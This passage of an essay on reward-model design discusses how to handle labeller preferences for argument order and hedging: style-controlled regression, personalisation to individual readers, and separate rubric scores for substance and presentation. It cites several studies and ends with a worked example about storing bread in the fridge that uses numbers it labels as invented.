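Correcting for argument order with a separate term in the formula is harder for a reward model than for a ranking. Arena gives each model one number for its strength, and that number can't depend on how a particular answer is arranged. A reward model takes the whole answer as input, so it can learn to favour an early conclusion even when the formula includes the separate term. Developers would have to reorder some answers and check that the scores stay the same.

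A more basic objection is that style can be part of what makes an answer good. Suppose two models get the same facts right, but one hedges the claims it often gets wrong and the other never hedges. Expert labellers notice this and choose the first model's answers 60% of the time. If hedged answers from other models win about as often, the regression attributes the preference to hedging and rates the two models as equally strong, so the first model gets no credit for being better calibrated.

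The regression could include a term for whether each hedge fits the evidence, but then someone would have to judge the evidence for every hedged claim, which is the work the statistical correction was meant to avoid. Controlling for argument order does less harm, though it would also treat any convenience readers get from an early conclusion as bias.

### Following each reader's preferences

A reward model could use the style preferences of the person asking instead of removing style preferences. For example, if someone tells a chatbot that they like tentative answers, the reward model would take this into account when it compares two replies.

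Ghate, Liu and colleagues (*EVALUESTEER*, 2025) tested whether reward models and automated judges can do this. They invented 288 users by combining 18 sets of values, taken from real answers to an international survey, with 16 combinations of preferences for length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote contrasting answers to 24 prompts and rewrote each in different styles. Six models then had to pick the answer a given user would prefer.

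The best model was right 42% of the time with no information about the user and about 75% of the time with the full profile, which contained roughly 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the statements relevant to the question, its accuracy rose above 99%. That figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues had kept only the prompts on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes under the same conditions. Still, the gap suggests that models can apply a relevant preference but often fail to find it in a long profile.

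Reward models followed stated preferences for confident or tentative answers about as accurately as preferences for length and reading difficulty, and about three points more accurately than preferences for warmth. Style preferences can also outweigh content. When one answer fitted the user's values and the other fitted their preferred style, and the prompt didn't say which mattered more, the models chose the answer in the preferred style about 33 percentage points more often than the other.

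The tentative answers in this test were also an odd thing to want, because GPT-4o had instructions to add "perhaps" and "I think" throughout and to include some self-doubt, whatever the evidence. Hedges were 23 times as common in the tentative versions as in the confident ones. A reward model that favours this style when users ask for it makes answers less well calibrated, and the users may not realise this.

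Few users will write out their preferences, and Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) give reasons in *Whose Norms?* to doubt that a company could guess them from nationality. They wrote scenarios in which a local norm conflicts with a person's own preference. In one, a guest in India would rather eat while the food is hot than wait for the host. They asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States what they would do and what would be socially appropriate.

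People agreed with each other least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people see more variety at home and rely on simpler ideas about places they don't know. If that holds for style, labellers who judge what suits readers abroad may agree because they share a stereotype.

The researchers also told six models to answer as someone of a participant's country, age and gender. This moved two models closer to the rates at which people chose each option, but DeepSeek's average error rose from 9.2 to 12.8 percentage points, and the other three changed little or got slightly worse. The choices were about how to behave at dinner or at work, so they are only indirect evidence of how people want an answer written.

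Even an accurate average would be wrong for many individuals. A system that chose a style based on nationality would have given conclusion-last answers to Takeshi Shibata, who urged Japanese writers to state their conclusions at the start of business documents. Some people also use a chatbot because they want the bluntness their colleagues avoid. The language of the question is a better clue than nationality, since people can want different styles in different languages, but it would also be wrong for many individuals.

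A reward model can learn from a person's own choices instead. Movva and colleagues tried this with the preference between paragraphs and lists. They first estimated one weight for everyone, then adjusted it for each annotator using 1 to 16 of that person's conversations. The personal weight stayed close to the general one when there were few conversations and moved away from it as more were added. The adjustment improved predictions of the annotators' other choices by up to 1.1% on a standard measure.

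That is a small gain, but it came from changing the weight on a single feature. Movva and colleagues deliberately chose a formatting feature, because a system that also learned each person's politics could tell people only what they already believe. Argument order would be similarly safe to personalise, but certainty would not, because someone who always picks the more confident answer would get increasingly overconfident ones.

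A system can also draw the wrong conclusion from a person's choice, as when somebody picks the conclusion-first answer for its better evidence and the system records a preference for that order. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct such mistakes. After each choice between two films or two responses to a moral dilemma, their program showed the person three guesses about their preferences, such as that they love emotional depth. One group could accept or delete each guess, and another could adjust it on a five-step scale.

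| Kind of correction | Change in accuracy, moral dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or delete | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

In all four cases, participants preferred descriptions of their taste that included their corrections to those the same program produced without them. This was true even for films in the first row, where the corrections didn't improve the predictions. People's approval of a profile is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

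Wojtowicz and colleagues also ran the program on chatbot answers, and it produced features such as conciseness, structure and clarity. Those features captured only about 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 15% to 17% for films, wines and dilemmas, and the researchers didn't test them on people. Showing people a list of guesses about their preferences, such as "you like the conclusion first", and letting them correct it seems a promising way to avoid stereotypes, but nobody yet knows how well it would work for style.

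### Scoring substance and presentation separately

Gaebler and colleagues split the reward into separate parts. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the constitution into 329 items, each with a definition and a scale. A model scores an answer on every relevant item, and the reward is a weighted sum:

reward = β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + …

The researchers estimate the starting weights (β) from a model's rankings of answers and can then change any of them by hand. For this to work, each item must describe a single behaviour, and a higher score must always mean more of it. That is why harsh feedback and soft feedback are separate items. By the same logic, a rubric for style would need separate items for claims that sound too certain, claims that sound too doubtful, and the position of the conclusion.

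Changing a weight affected how the trained models behaved. In one experiment, models rated the same text after the user said they liked or disliked it. Stronger penalties on sycophancy made the two ratings more alike, including for a type of text that wasn't in the training data. Gaebler and colleagues also changed the weights for political arguments and helpfulness, but not for hedging or argument order.

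In another experiment, closer to the problem of conventions, they altered preference labels to increasingly favour jobs that fit gender stereotypes, then trained ordinary and rubric-based reward models on them. Language models trained with the ordinary reward models recommended stereotypical jobs more and more often, while those trained with the rubric-based ones changed little. The rubric had an item for treating men and women differently but none for which of them benefits, so the rubric-based reward models could not directly learn the stereotype.

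Leaving order out of a rubric should protect against a bias towards early conclusions in the same way, but this could fail if the judge gives conclusion-first answers higher marks for clarity. Clarity would then be a proxy for order, and training would still push the model towards early conclusions. Gaebler and colleagues warn about this kind of substitution for any behaviour that a rubric leaves out.

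The method also depends on judges who can score each item separately. In work on sycophancy and discrimination, Gaebler and colleagues told the judge to ignore differences in wording, organisation and tone. Hosking and colleagues found that people don't reliably follow such instructions. Some automated judges also rejected correct answers because they contained a hedge. Developers could test a judge by moving an answer's conclusion or softening its wording and checking whether the marks for evidence change.

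Hedges should be judged as part of an answer's substance, but not just by counting them. A better score would compare what readers infer from a hedge with how often such claims are true. Developers could show a phrase to readers of each language, ask how likely the claim sounds, and square the difference between their average answer and how often the model is right on similar questions. Readers of the same language disagree, so a fuller version would calculate the squared difference for each reader and then average the results.

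Someone still has to choose the weights, which set how much an early conclusion counts compared with a better-calibrated claim, but others can now see and change them.

### Two answers about bread

Here are two answers to the question about keeping bread in the fridge:

- **Plain, conclusion first:** You shouldn't keep bread in the fridge. Starch firms up faster in the cold, so a loaf goes stale sooner there than on the counter.
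- **Hedged, conclusion last:** Starch firms up faster in the cold, so a loaf goes stale sooner in the fridge than on the counter. You probably shouldn't keep bread in the fridge.

Both answers give the same advice for the same reason, so they are right equally often. Suppose the advice holds in 80% of kitchens, but readers take the plain version to mean that it holds in 95% and the version with "probably" to mean 75%. Both answers score 2 points for content. The labels add 0.85 for an early conclusion (a 70% preference) and 0.40 for plain wording (a 60% preference). All these numbers are invented, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

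| Approach | Plain, conclusion first | Hedged, conclusion last |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled labels, uncorrected | 3.25 | 2.00 |
| Published standard | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Style control | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Fitted to a reader who shares the majority's taste | 3.25 | 2.00 |
| Fitted to a reader with the opposite taste | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Separate scores: substance | 1.55 | 1.95 |
| Separate scores: presentation | 1.00 | 0.00 |

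Without any correction, the reward model predicts that the plain answer wins 78% of the time, entirely because of its style.

Under the published standard in this example, an answer earns one point for stating its conclusion early and one for hedging when its advice has exceptions. Each answer follows one rule and breaks the other, so they tie. A company that cared more about speed than calibration could break the tie by giving more weight to the rule about early conclusions. Users could see this only if the company published the weights as well as the rules.

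Style control produces a tie for a different reason. It removes the 0.85 and the 0.40, leaving only the content. That is fair for order, but it also discards the hedged answer's advantage of giving readers a more accurate idea of how often the advice holds. If the developers controlled only for order, the plain answer would win by 0.40, because the labellers' preference for plain wording would still count.

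Fitting the score to each reader gives opposite results to two people who ask the same question. Each gets the answer they like, but the reader with the majority's taste gets the less well-calibrated one, and the score doesn't show this.

For the separate scores, the penalty for poor calibration is 20 times the squared gap between how often readers infer the advice is right and how often it is. The plain answer loses 20 × (0.95 − 0.80)² = 0.45, and the hedged one loses 20 × (0.75 − 0.80)² = 0.05. The hedged answer is therefore ahead by 0.40 on substance, while the plain one is ahead by 1 on presentation. If the scores must be combined for training, the plain answer wins only when the weight on presentation is above 0.40. If the advice held in 95% of kitchens, the plain answer would lose nothing and the hedged one would lose 0.80, so the plain answer would win on both scores.

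Scoring substance and presentation separately also helps identify an answer that neither writer gave, such as "You probably shouldn't keep bread in the fridge", followed by the reason. This answer would score 1.95 for substance and 1 for presentation, at least as good as either original on both. The uncorrected reward model would give it 2.85, which is still lower than its score for the plain version.
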